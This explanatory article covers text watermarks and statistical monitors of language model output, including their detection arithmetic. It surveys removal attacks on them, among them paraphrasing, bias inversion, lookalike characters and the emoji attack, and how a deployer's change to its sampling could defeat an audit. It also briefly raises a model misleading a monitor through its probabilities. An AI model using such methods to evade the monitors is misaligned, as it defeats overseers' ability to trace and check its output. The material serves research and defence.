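# What watermark removal attacks teach about statistical monitors of language model output

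## What do text watermarks and other statistical monitors measure?

A text watermark is a statistical signal, invisible to readers, that a company plants in its language model's output as the model writes. A detector finds it with a hypothesis test that checks whether certain word choices appear more often than chance would explain. Watermark detectors are one kind of statistical monitor, a tool that judges a text or a batch of texts by comparing its statistics with those of some source. Other examples are software that guesses whether an essay came from a chatbot and tests of whether a company serves the model it advertises.

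Since 2023, researchers have removed, reverse-engineered and forged text watermarks in many experiments. No other statistical monitor has such an extensive record of attacks. How far these results apply to other monitors depends on what each one measures and who can influence the measurement.

### Tokens, scores and errors

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

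The random draw affects some tokens more than others. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" are likely continuations, and a random number determines which one is chosen. After "2 + 2 =", the random number has almost no effect because one token is nearly certain. Entropy measures this variation and is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one token takes nearly all the probability.

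A monitor reduces what it examines to a single number and compares that number with a threshold. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks on watermarks, describes all watermark detectors this way. The detector uses the secret key to compute a score S for the text, and flags the text if S is at least a threshold τ. Other monitors do the same without a key.

The threshold determines a monitor's false positive rate and its power. The false positive rate is the share of texts the monitor flags among those it should not flag. Power is the probability that it flags what it is meant to catch, usually called the true positive rate when the monitor tests single texts. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a power figure means little without the false positive rate. Even a low false positive rate matters at scale, since a detector with a rate of 1% would flag about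 10,000 of every million essays that people wrote themselves.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that most later attacks take as their target. It changes the model's logits just before each draw, in four steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, takes the preceding token and a secret key.
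2. That number seeds a random generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Softmax and sampling proceed as usual.

The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always green. The hash can use more than one preceding token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* mostly uses one, while the follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), treats the number of preceding tokens, h, as a design choice.

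With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally good, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time instead of 50%. But if the preceding word is "Barack" and the model gives "Obama", which happens to be red, a probability of 99%, the combined share of the alternatives rises only from 1% to about 7%, even if they are all green. The boost therefore mostly affects places where the choice of word hardly matters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. It allows confident detection from only 16 tokens, but it can prevent the model from writing "Obama" at all.

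To detect the watermark, one needs the key and the text, though no access to the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens from someone who does not know the rule, each token has a chance γ of being green, so the expected count is γT and its standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the actual count is G, the z-score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

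The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected by chance. If γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If it contains 100, then z = (100 − 50)/6.1, or about 8.2. The probability of a count this high in unmarked text is below one in a trillion.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They tested the detector on about 500 continuations of news text, each 200 tokens long, generated by the open model OPT-1.3B with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At these settings, the detector flags texts with more than 128 green tokens. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were mainly low-entropy ones, typically passages where the model was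 reciting something a human had written. The detector caught every text outside the lowest-entropy quarter.

The false positive rate depends on the threshold and the probability of exceeding it by chance, whereas the miss rate depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words.

The arithmetic depends on the colours of different tokens being independent, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography of Obama written by a human has a green token every time it mentions his full name, and the detector may flag it as watermarked. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

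### Watermarks that act on the sampling step

The green-list scheme changes the next-token distribution, which slightly changes the text that the model tends to write. A second family of schemes leaves the distribution alone and replaces the source of randomness used to sample each token. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but an observer who knows the digits can recognise afterwards that the moves came from them.

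SynthID-Text is the best-known member of this family. Google DeepMind published it in 2024 in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It chooses each token by a knockout tournament. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. For a tournament of m layers, the software draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed. It then uses the key and the last few tokens to assign each candidate a random-looking bit, called a g-value, for each layer. In layer 1, the candidates are compared in pairs and the one with the higher g-value advances, with a coin flip to break ties. The winners are paired again in layer 2 and compared on that layer's g-values, and so on until one token remains.

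Tournament winners have more 1s among their g-values than chance would give them, and that surplus is the watermark. Omidi and colleagues illustrate the tournament with a model naming a tropical fruit, which picks mango with probability 0.50, lychee with 0.30, papaya with 0.15 and durian with 0.05. Two random candidates are the same fruit with probability 0.365, in which case the winner's g-value still averages 0.5. When they differ, the winner has the larger of two independent bits, which averages 0.75. The overall first-layer average is therefore about 0.66. Later layers add less because the surviving candidates are increasingly likely to be the same token.

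The detector recomputes all g-values of a text and, in the simplest version, takes their mean. Unmarked text averages 0.5. A text of 200 tokens under 30 layers has 6,000 g-values, so even a small surplus is detectable. Omidi and colleagues derive a formula that gives a threshold of about 0.515 for a false positive rate of 1%. They also cite the original results for 400-token texts from the open model Gemma-7B. At the same 1% rate, a more elaborate score than the mean detected 85% of the marked texts, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

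The literature calls a watermark "distortion-free" if it leaves the distribution of a single response unchanged. The tournament can achieve this because its g-values don't depend on how probable a token is. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate is equally likely to win, so the winner follows the model's own distribution. But a deployed system uses one key or a few, and each key always favours the same continuations after the same preceding tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that this makes repeated responses to one prompt more alike than they would otherwise be. Someone who collects thousands of responses may therefore notice the watermark, even though a reader of one response could not. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, which alters the distribution of single responses to get a stronger signal. Cryptographers have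 also designed "undetectable" watermarks, which no efficient test can find without the key.

Low entropy also limits this family. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection was near chance on computer code.

### Text watermarks in use

Google has marked text from its Gemini consumer products with SynthID-Text since 2024. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the newsletter writer Luiza Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

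The code is voluntary and accepts watermarking as one technique among several. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part for providers.

Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, the media, independent researchers and some other organisations.

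Anthropic has not disclosed much about the deployed system, including how many preceding tokens the key depends on and how the company calibrated its detector. Outsiders can measure SynthID-Text on open models, as Nemecek and colleagues did, but only the company can know the deployed detector's false positive rate on real essays.

### Keys and batches

Both detectors described so far are keyed monitors, which look for a signal that someone planted using a secret key. An unkeyed monitor looks for statistical patterns that the model's output has even without a planted signal. Anthropic makes the same distinction between its watermark and commercial detection software such as Pangram, whose makers do not have the key. This software detects habits of phrasing, for instance frequent use of the word "quietly".

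The key matters most for false positives. A green-list detector tests the hypothesis that the writer did not know the rule. The writer could be a poet, a chemist or another company's model, because the randomness lies in the key. Apart from the trouble with repeated phrases, the designer can calculate the false positive rate without collecting any human text. The maker of an unkeyed detector has to measure the rate on a sample of human writing, and the result holds only for similar writing. People who naturally write like a chatbot run a higher risk of being falsely flagged, and there is no formula for how much higher. But a keyed monitor requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model, and it cannot detect text from any other model.

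Monitors also differ in how much text they test at once. In the z-score, the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T. If a weak watermark raises the green share from 25% to 27%, z is about 0.7 for one text of 200 tokens, which could easily occur by chance, but about 6.5 for a hundred such texts combined. A batch can therefore reveal a shift that is undetectable in any single text, which is why tests of a model's identity use many responses.

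Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, used a batch of answers to look for Claude's watermark without the key. The prompts asked the model to write a short opening such as "I ate", then a 40-digit number, then one of four fruits. There were ten openings and nine numbers, and the numbers differed only in their last digit. If the keyed watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the last digit should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction whatever the opening. A single answer contains only one fruit and can't reveal such a shift, so the audit collected thousands.

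In September 2026, the share of the model's most frequent fruit varied by 0.57 across the last digits on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked. It varied by 0.07 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An open model without a watermark also reached 0.59 on the same kind of test because of its own associations between digits and fruit.

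Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the two older models to its list. Sonnet 5 now gave 0.47 on the same prompts, with no refusals and a pattern across digits close to Fable's. A built-in bias toward certain digits is unlikely to appear within two months in a model that had not otherwise changed, so a watermark with shared keys is the likelier cause. Haiku 4.5, also on the list by then, still showed no clear shift, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why.

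### Who watches whom

Watermarks, unkeyed AI-text detectors and audits of deployed models use the same statistics, but the parties involved have quite different relationships. The table compares the three. The deployer is the party that runs the model and returns its output to users.

| | Watermark | AI-text detector | Audit of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | The deployer, or anyone with access to its detector | A school, publisher or platform | A customer, researcher or regulator |
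| Party under watch | Whoever passes on the text | Whoever submits the text | The deployer |
| What the watcher sees | The text and the key | The text | Answers to prompts of the watcher's choice |
| What the other party sees | Marked outputs, sometimes the detector's verdict | The text, often the detector's score | Every incoming query, and the test method if it is public |
| What the other party can change | The finished text, sometimes the sampling settings | The text, and the choice of model and prompt | The model, the sampling, the refusals and each single answer |

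In the first two columns the adversary mostly works on finished text, but in an audit it runs the system that produces the evidence. Desyatirikov shows that a small change to that system can defeat a test, even without any intent to deceive. SynthID-Text normally skips the watermark when the same few preceding tokens come up a second time within a response. On an open model, Desyatirikov changed the software so that an occurrence in the prompt also counted as the first. The watermark stayed active in ordinary writing, but an established test that has the model copy a phrase from the prompt found nothing. More samples would not have helped, because the text at the measured position was unmarked.

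The model itself could also be an adversary. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and the deployer's software then adds the watermark and samples the token. The model could therefore mislead a monitor only through the probabilities it computes.

Researchers classify attacks on watermarks by their aim. Scrubbing is changing watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it. Stealing is estimating the watermark's secret rules, such as its green list, from the model's outputs. Spoofing is producing text that a detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the key nor the model's parameters, and they stress that the three attacks are connected, because an attacker can use a stolen green list to remove or forge a watermark. Spoofing usually depends on stealing, but scrubbing does not, since an attacker can have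 another model reword the text.

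## How does paraphrasing remove a watermark?

A green-list detector checks exact tokens in an exact order. Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but replaces many of its tokens. If the paraphraser doesn't have the key, the new tokens are green only at the rate expected by chance, so the surplus of green tokens shrinks while the chance variation in the count stays the same. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes a watermark for models with public weights, describes this as diluting the statistical pattern.

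### The arithmetic of dilution

The h tokens before each token determine its green list, so each check depends on a window of h + 1 tokens. Changing one token disrupts its own check and the next h checks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens has 100 green ones instead of the 50 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 8.2. If a paraphraser replaces 30% of the tokens at random, each window of h+1 tokens stays intact with probability 0.7^(h+1). With h = 1, about 49% of the windows stay intact, so the surplus falls from 50 green tokens to 24.5, and z falls to 24.5/6.1, or about 4.0. With h = 4, only 17% stay intact and z falls to about 1.4, a value that roughly one unmarked text in twelve would exceed.

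A longer text can make up for some of the loss, since z grows with the square root of the length. At h = 4, the text would need about 1,700 tokens to reach z = 4 again. The table also includes h = 0, where a single green list applies to every position, as in the Unigram scheme.

| Preceding tokens used (h) | Checks that survive | z for 200 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5.7 | 100 |
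| 1 | 49% | 4.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 17% | 1.4 | 1,700 |

The calculation assumes that edits are independent, that the text keeps its length, that the surplus is spread evenly over the text and that a spoiled check comes out green with probability γ. Real paraphrases can do less or more damage than calculated. Edits tend to cluster, which reduces the damage. If the 60 replaced tokens formed one block, they would spoil only 64 checks at h = 4, and z would still be about 5.6. But a paraphraser mostly changes words that have good alternatives, which is where the watermark had the most influence.

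The measurements follow the table's order. Zhang and colleagues replaced random tokens with synonyms in text from OPT-1.3B and computed the AUC, the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one. With 30% of tokens changed, the AUC was 0.998 for Unigram, 0.984 for the green-list watermark with h = 1, and 0.854 for SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text looks back four tokens in the configuration that Li and colleagues describe for the same toolkit. These schemes differ in more than h, but Li and colleagues also varied h within the green-list scheme. On Llama 3.1 8B, their best general paraphraser removed the watermark while keeping acceptable quality in about 60% of texts with h = 1 and 80% with h = 3.

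An edit can do more damage if it changes how the text is split into tokens. Replacing the "t" in "letter" with a lookalike character can turn one token into three. Those three are green only by chance, and the next h checks fail too. In the example with h = 1, 60 such edits would lengthen the text to 320 tokens without adding to the surplus, and z would drop to about 3.2 instead of 4.0. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on three watermarks, changing one character in 10% of the tokens defeated the detector for 16.7% of texts on average, compared with 7.4% for synonyms. When 50% of the tokens were changed, character edits removed the green-list watermark from at least 98% of texts.

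Swapping letters for lookalike characters can remove a watermark, and a reader may not notice the change. Software can change lookalikes back to ordinary letters before it scores the text, and a spell-checker can repair typos. Zhang and colleagues argue that some other edit will still work against any fixed defence of this kind, and they report that a mixture of edits defeated the defences they considered.

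Dilution doesn't require changing the marked words. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into 2,000 tokens of human writing, the surplus of 50 remains, but the standard deviation of the count rises to about 20 and z falls to 2.5. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with SynthID-Text in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* and measured an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector that scores shorter stretches separately should do better because the marked passage is still intact, but it would not help against a paraphrase that changes words throughout.

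### Removal at acceptable quality

In early tests, watermarks held up fairly well against paraphrasing. DIPPER, a language model trained in 2023 to paraphrase, became the standard test. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) recounts that watermarks withstood its paraphrases better than unkeyed detectors did. According to *SemTrace* (2026), reliability studies from the same period found that some watermark evidence survives moderate rewriting if the detector has enough text.

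Later benchmarks tested many more combinations of watermarks and attacks. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought together 10 watermarks and 12 attacks on one platform. MarkSec (Li and colleagues, September 2026) has fewer of each, but it checks for each output whether the attack both removed the watermark and left the text usable.

Li and colleagues generated watermarked text with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The prompts came from web pages, general instructions and book-report assignments, 100 of each. The six watermarks were the green-list scheme, Unigram, SynthID-Text, a semantic watermark called SIR, and two schemes, UW and DIP, that shift probability between tokens in a way meant to keep the average distribution unchanged. They set the detectors' thresholds to target a false positive rate of 1%.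 The experiment produced 26,096 attacked texts.

Each attack has two success rates. Raw removal is the share of texts detected before the attack that the detector no longer flags afterwards. Quality-constrained success is the share of all attacked texts that went from detected to undetected and also received at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, an open model built to grade text. The averages for the web-page prompts follow.

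| Attack | How it works | Raw removal | Quality-constrained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | A dedicated paraphrasing model rewords the text | 82% | 59% |
| LLMP | A general language model rewrites the whole passage | 87% | 69% |
| SIRA | A model finds the least predictable spans and rewrites only those | 90% | 51% |
| RW | A search makes many small rewrites and checks their quality | 79% | 36% |
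| SA | A search edits tokens using the marked model's own probabilities | 85% | 29% |

SIRA removes the most watermarks, but having a language model rewrite the passage (LLMP) succeeds more often when the output must also be good quality. SIRA blanks out the least predictable words and has a model fill the gaps. Those words carry much of the watermark, but also much of the content, such as names, figures and specific claims, so replacing them can lose the text's meaning. LLMP gives the model the full passage, so it can change the wording without having to guess the facts.

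The gap between removing a watermark and doing so while preserving quality is clearest for SynthID-Text. On Llama, SIRA removed 87% of the detected watermarks, but its success rate was only 43% when the text also had to pass a quality test. The same two rates for LLMP were 89% and 85%. SA did worse than SIRA. On Llama and Qwen together, it removed 186 of 191 detected watermarks, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed the quality test. LLMP removed 178 of 192, and 170 passed. On Qwen alone, however, SIRA was slightly ahead of LLMP, with 87% against 85%.

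The two percentages have different denominators, so a low success rate can mean that the detector found few watermarks to begin with, rather than that the watermark is robust. When DIPPER attacked the DIP watermark on Llama, the detector had recognised only 57% of the texts before the attack. DIPPER removed the watermark from all of these, but its quality-constrained success was 49%. Most of the shortfall from 100% reflects the weak watermark, and only a small part reflects poor paraphrases. Similarly, LLMP's success against SynthID-Text on Llama and Qwen fell from 85% for web pages to 52% for general instructions, although it removed 112 of the 113 watermarks that the detector had found in the general-instruction texts.

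A model assigned the quality scores, and no human raters checked them. Li and colleagues did screen the outputs for empty, repetitive or unrelated text and found 254 invalid ones. LLMP still led on all three sets of prompts when they counted those as failures, and it still led on web pages when they raised the required grade to 4.

They also tested five attacks that first estimate the green-list watermark's secret rules and then use the estimate to edit the text. Four of them did worse than DIPPER in every setting. The fifth, B4, learns to imitate the watermarked model. It came within 3 percentage points of DIPPER in three of the four settings and beat it by 13 points in the fourth. Estimating the rules therefore added little to what ordinary paraphrasing could remove.

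An attack's reported success rate also depends on how the study defines success. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested attacks on 100 texts watermarked with Unigram, whose average z-score was 8.43. Paraphrasing with Pegasus, a small model, lowered the average to 0.93. The paper counted an attack as successful only if z fell below 0, which gives Pegasus a success rate of 23%. But the highest score of any Pegasus paraphrase was 3.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed all of them. Translating the texts into French, German or Spanish and back left the average above 6, presumably because many of the original words returned.

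Moving the watermark from the sampling software into the model's weights doesn't prevent dilution either. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) introduces such a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. The method trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour green tokens. To detect the watermark, the owner runs a suspect text through its own copy of the model, finds the positions where those experts were active and checks the tokens that follow.

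On texts of 300 tokens from eight models, this detector caught 92.5% on average at a false positive rate of 1%. After another model had paraphrased the texts, it caught only 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from a DeepSeek model. It still caught 60% to 66% when, instead of paraphrasing, an adversary trained the stolen models further on ordinary text for 1,000 steps. Paraphrasing weakens this detector in two ways, as it does a green list with h = 1 or more. It replaces the tokens under test, and it changes the context that determines where and how to test them.

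### Steering the paraphrase away from the original words

Ordinary paraphrases often keep too much of the original wording to remove a watermark. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (Hwang, Park and Ok, 2026) compared three rewriting models on seven watermarks. With a plain instruction to paraphrase, Llama 3.1 8B defeated the detector for 80% of texts on average, the larger 70B version for 74%, and GPT-4o-mini for 50%. A more capable model is therefore no better at removal by default, and a light, faithful rewrite may leave enough of the watermark for the detector to find.

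The bias inversion attack lowers the probability that the rewriting model will reuse the most surprising words of the original. This reverses the watermark's boost to green words, though the attacker has to guess which words those were. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

A rough guess at which tokens are green can be good enough, because the attacker only has to keep the average probability of choosing one low enough. For a text of N tokens, a detector's threshold corresponds to some share of green tokens, which is about 63% with γ = 0.5, N = 230 and a threshold of z = 4. If the rewriter's probability of choosing a green token, averaged over the text, stays below this share by a margin m, then by a theorem the probability of detection is at most exp(−Nm²/2). A margin of 0.1 gives a bound of 32%, and a margin of 0.2 gives 1%.

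In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, bias inversion defeated the detector for 98% to 100% of texts, whichever of the three models did the rewriting. For SIR, the most resistant of the seven watermarks, removing the watermark more reliably meant preserving less of the meaning. As the pressure against reusing words increased, a score for overlap with the original fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and the success rate rose from 54% to 99.6%. A language model's rating of how well the meaning survived fell from 4.76 to 4.24 out of 5. Increasing the pressure further did not raise the success rate, and it reduced the rating below 3.

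These success rates are not directly comparable with MarkSec's, because they depend on each watermark's default threshold. For the green-list scheme this was z = 4, which is easier to evade than a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Hwang and colleagues also tested longer, 600-token texts from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. After bias inversion, the detector caught 4% of the texts, and their meaning score was 4.14. After SIRA, it caught 21%, and the meaning score was only 1.33, which supports Li and colleagues' finding that SIRA often ruins the text when it removes a watermark.

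### Watermarks tied to meaning

If paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning, an obvious response is to attach the watermark to the meaning. SIR attaches it to the meaning of the preceding text, using an embedding model that turns text into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the numbers determine which next tokens the watermark favours. Rewording the preceding text changes the numbers only slightly, so the favoured tokens stay nearly the same.

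This protects a check against changes in the words before it, but a paraphraser may still replace the checked token itself with a synonym that the watermark doesn't favour. In the dilution example, even with a perfectly stable context, a 30% edit would leave 70% of the checks intact, the same as with a fixed green list.

Han and colleagues combined SIR with SynthID-Text in a scheme called SynGuard. It adds the preferences of both watermarks to the model's logits, and its detector takes a weighted average of the two scores. They tested it on texts of 200 tokens from small open models and measured F1, which combines the share of marked texts that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They report an average improvement of 11.1% over SynthID-Text alone. The results for four of the attacks were:

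| Attack | SynthID-Text, F1 | SynGuard, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Pasting into human text ten times as long | 0.788 | 0.891 |
| DIPPER, changing words and order | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.711 | 0.777 |

SynGuard is slower than SynthID-Text because it also has to run the embedding model. On the same hardware, SynGuard took 12.93 seconds per text, about twice as long as SynthID-Text at 6.09 seconds.

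The size of SynGuard's benefit is uncertain. Han and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack after seeing the scores, so the false positive rates vary. In the DIPPER test, SynthID-Text caught 89.5% of marked texts while flagging 23% of human ones. SynGuard caught 90% and flagged 5%. That is an improvement, but a 5% false positive rate is still far too high for judging individual essays. The DIPPER setting was also mild, with a sixth of the word variation that Li and colleagues used.

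Han and colleagues offer a proof that SynGuard survives any change that preserves meaning. The proof assumes that the watermark will, on average, favour new words in a similar context about as strongly as the old ones. Bias inversion is evidence against this assumption, because it removed SIR, the component of SynGuard that is supposed to survive such changes, from more than 98% of texts while mostly preserving their meaning.

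Other schemes mark whole sentences. SemStamp, as described in *SemTrace*, divides the space of sentence embeddings into regions and uses a key to select some of them. The model then generates candidates for each sentence until one falls in a selected region. Swapping a few words usually leaves the sentence in its region, so the watermark can still be detected even though the tokens have changed.

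But a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. If the key selects a quarter of the regions, a text of ten sentences needs at least eight in selected regions to reach z = 4, so moving three sentences out of those regions is enough to hide the watermark. Rewriting a whole paragraph can also reorder, merge or split sentences. *SAMark* (2026) addresses reordering by using each sentence's meaning alone to determine its favoured region. *SemField* (2026) scores the whole document and proves that reordering intact sentences leaves the score unchanged, and that adding or deleting sentences changes it only by a limited amount. The reordering guarantee doesn't cover merged or split sentences, because they are no longer intact. Hwang and colleagues found that bias inversion also worked against sentence-level watermarks and attribute this to such changes in sentence boundaries.

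Developers can also improve the detector without changing the watermark. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trains a classifier on features of the signal that persist through up to eight rounds of paraphrasing. The classifier separated marked from unmarked text better than a single z-score for the whole text. But its users have to measure the false positive rate on human writing, as they would with an unkeyed detector.

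### Monitors without a key

Unkeyed detectors of AI writing also depend on wording, so paraphrasing weakens them too. *SemTrace* cites work in which repeated paraphrasing substantially reduced the accuracy of both trained detectors and watermark detectors. Unkeyed detectors fared worse in the DIPPER experiments, which is plausible because they have to distinguish a faint trace of a model's habits from the differences among human writers. With a watermark, the key fixes how many green tokens to expect by chance, so even a small remaining surplus counts as evidence.

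A longer text can make up for a weakened watermark if part of the signal survives paraphrasing. When a share s of the original surplus remains, the text must be 1/s² times as long to reach its original z-score, or four times as long if half survives and about 35 times as long if 17% does. If none of the signal survives, neither a longer text nor a batch of ten thousand responses makes the watermark detectable.

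Longer samples can also make an unkeyed monitor mistake a genre's habits for a model's, because its reference sample of human writing never matches a new genre exactly. Suppose legal writing naturally contains slightly more of some phrase than the reference does. The difference is too small to distinguish from noise in one page, but over a thousand pages it becomes statistically significant, just as a model's real habits would. A green-list detector avoids this problem if it counts each repeated phrase only once.

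Paraphrased text also carries the statistical patterns of whoever rewrote it. If another language model did the rewriting, a general detector of machine-written text may still respond to that model's patterns, but a test designed to recognise the original model would be examining a different model's wording.

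## What can be gained by controlling sampling or seeing the detector's score?

Anyone with a watermarked text can paraphrase it, but some adversaries can do more. Whoever runs the model controls how tokens are sampled, so they can prevent a watermark from forming. Someone with access to a detector can test each draft before using it, and a detailed score also shows which words to change.

### Entropy and temperature

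A watermark can only influence choices the model leaves open. This influence is easy to calculate for the Gumbel-max scheme, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate token a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all keys, each token still wins with probability p, but winners tend to have a high r. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text.

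In unmarked text, this score averages 1 per token. In marked text, a token chosen from n equally likely options averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for two options and about 2.9 for ten. If the model had only one option, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

An unmarked text of 200 tokens therefore scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the model had two equally likely options at every position, the marked text scores 300 on average, a z-score of about 7. If only one position in ten had two such options, the average is 210 and the z-score is about 0.7. *TextSeal* (2026), which builds on Gumbel-max, proves that the expected surplus over the unmarked average is at least 0.64 times the entropy of the text.

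Temperature changes the entropy directly. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. In the earlier example of a model naming a tropical fruit, the winners' g-values in SynthID-Text's first layer average 0.66 at temperature 1, 0.62 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.2. Based on this layer alone, a detector would need about 20 times as much text at 0.2 as at 1. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the key has no effect on the choice. Raising the temperature strengthens the signal, but *Signature filtering* (2026), which proposes an improved detection method, notes that it also makes the text more random.

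The green-list scheme can keep some signal even at temperature 0, because adding δ to a green token's logit still raises it above a red token's logit that was higher by less than δ.

API customers can often set the temperature, along with top_k and top_p, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Anthropic's warning about six of its older models covers all three settings.

Some text, such as computer code, has low entropy at any normal sampling setting. When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUC was 0.78 and 0.82 for answers to open-ended questions, but 0.55 and 0.57 for solutions to programming problems. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical to those the model wrote from the same random seed without a watermark, so no detector could tell them apart. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached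 200 tokens.

Watermark designers can make better use of the little entropy in a predictable text. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) proves that detection of low-entropy text depends on the tail of the distribution from which a scheme draws its token scores. A scheme that occasionally gives very high scores can therefore get more evidence from the few tokens where the model had plausible alternatives.

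Low temperature weakens a sampling-based watermark, but it should help unkeyed detectors that look for predictable wording, because it makes the text more typical of a machine.

### Running the model without its watermark

In most schemes, the software that runs the model adds the watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with ordinary sampling. The resulting text has no watermark. According to *SOLO* (2026), a watermarked deployment of the open-source serving program vLLM also lets requests opt out of its Gumbel-max watermark, which otherwise marks all output.

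The alternative is to put the watermark into the weights. *OpenStamp* does this by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into logits, so ordinary sampling software produces watermarked text. An adversary can still try to train the watermark away, although OpenStamp resisted this better than earlier watermarks for open models.

A user who can't change the sampling software may still be able to disrupt the watermark with an instruction. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to insert an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reproduce a December 2022 demonstration on ChatGPT. If the green list depends on one preceding token, the model chooses each word using a list determined by an emoji. After the deletion, the detector computes each list from the previous word instead, so words are green only by chance. The z-score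 falls to around zero, although the model wrote every remaining word.

*Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark for watermarks, concludes that this attack defeats every scheme whose randomness depends on the text. Unigram mostly withstands it because its green list never changes. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test with asterisks instead of emojis, in which the detector still caught 88.8% of Unigram texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 75.5% with SIR, which depends on the meaning of the preceding text.

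The attack wastes tokens and may make the writing worse. A deployer can also try to filter out requests that use it. An unkeyed detector receives only the cleaned text, so the deleted symbols affect its result only if they changed how the model wrote.

### Tournament layers in SynthID-Text

Omidi and colleagues analyse how the number of layers in SynthID-Text's tournament affects detection. The winners' g-values in a layer average (3 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two candidates are the same token. C rises from layer to layer until it reaches 1, after which the g-values in any further layer average 0.5, as they do in unmarked text.

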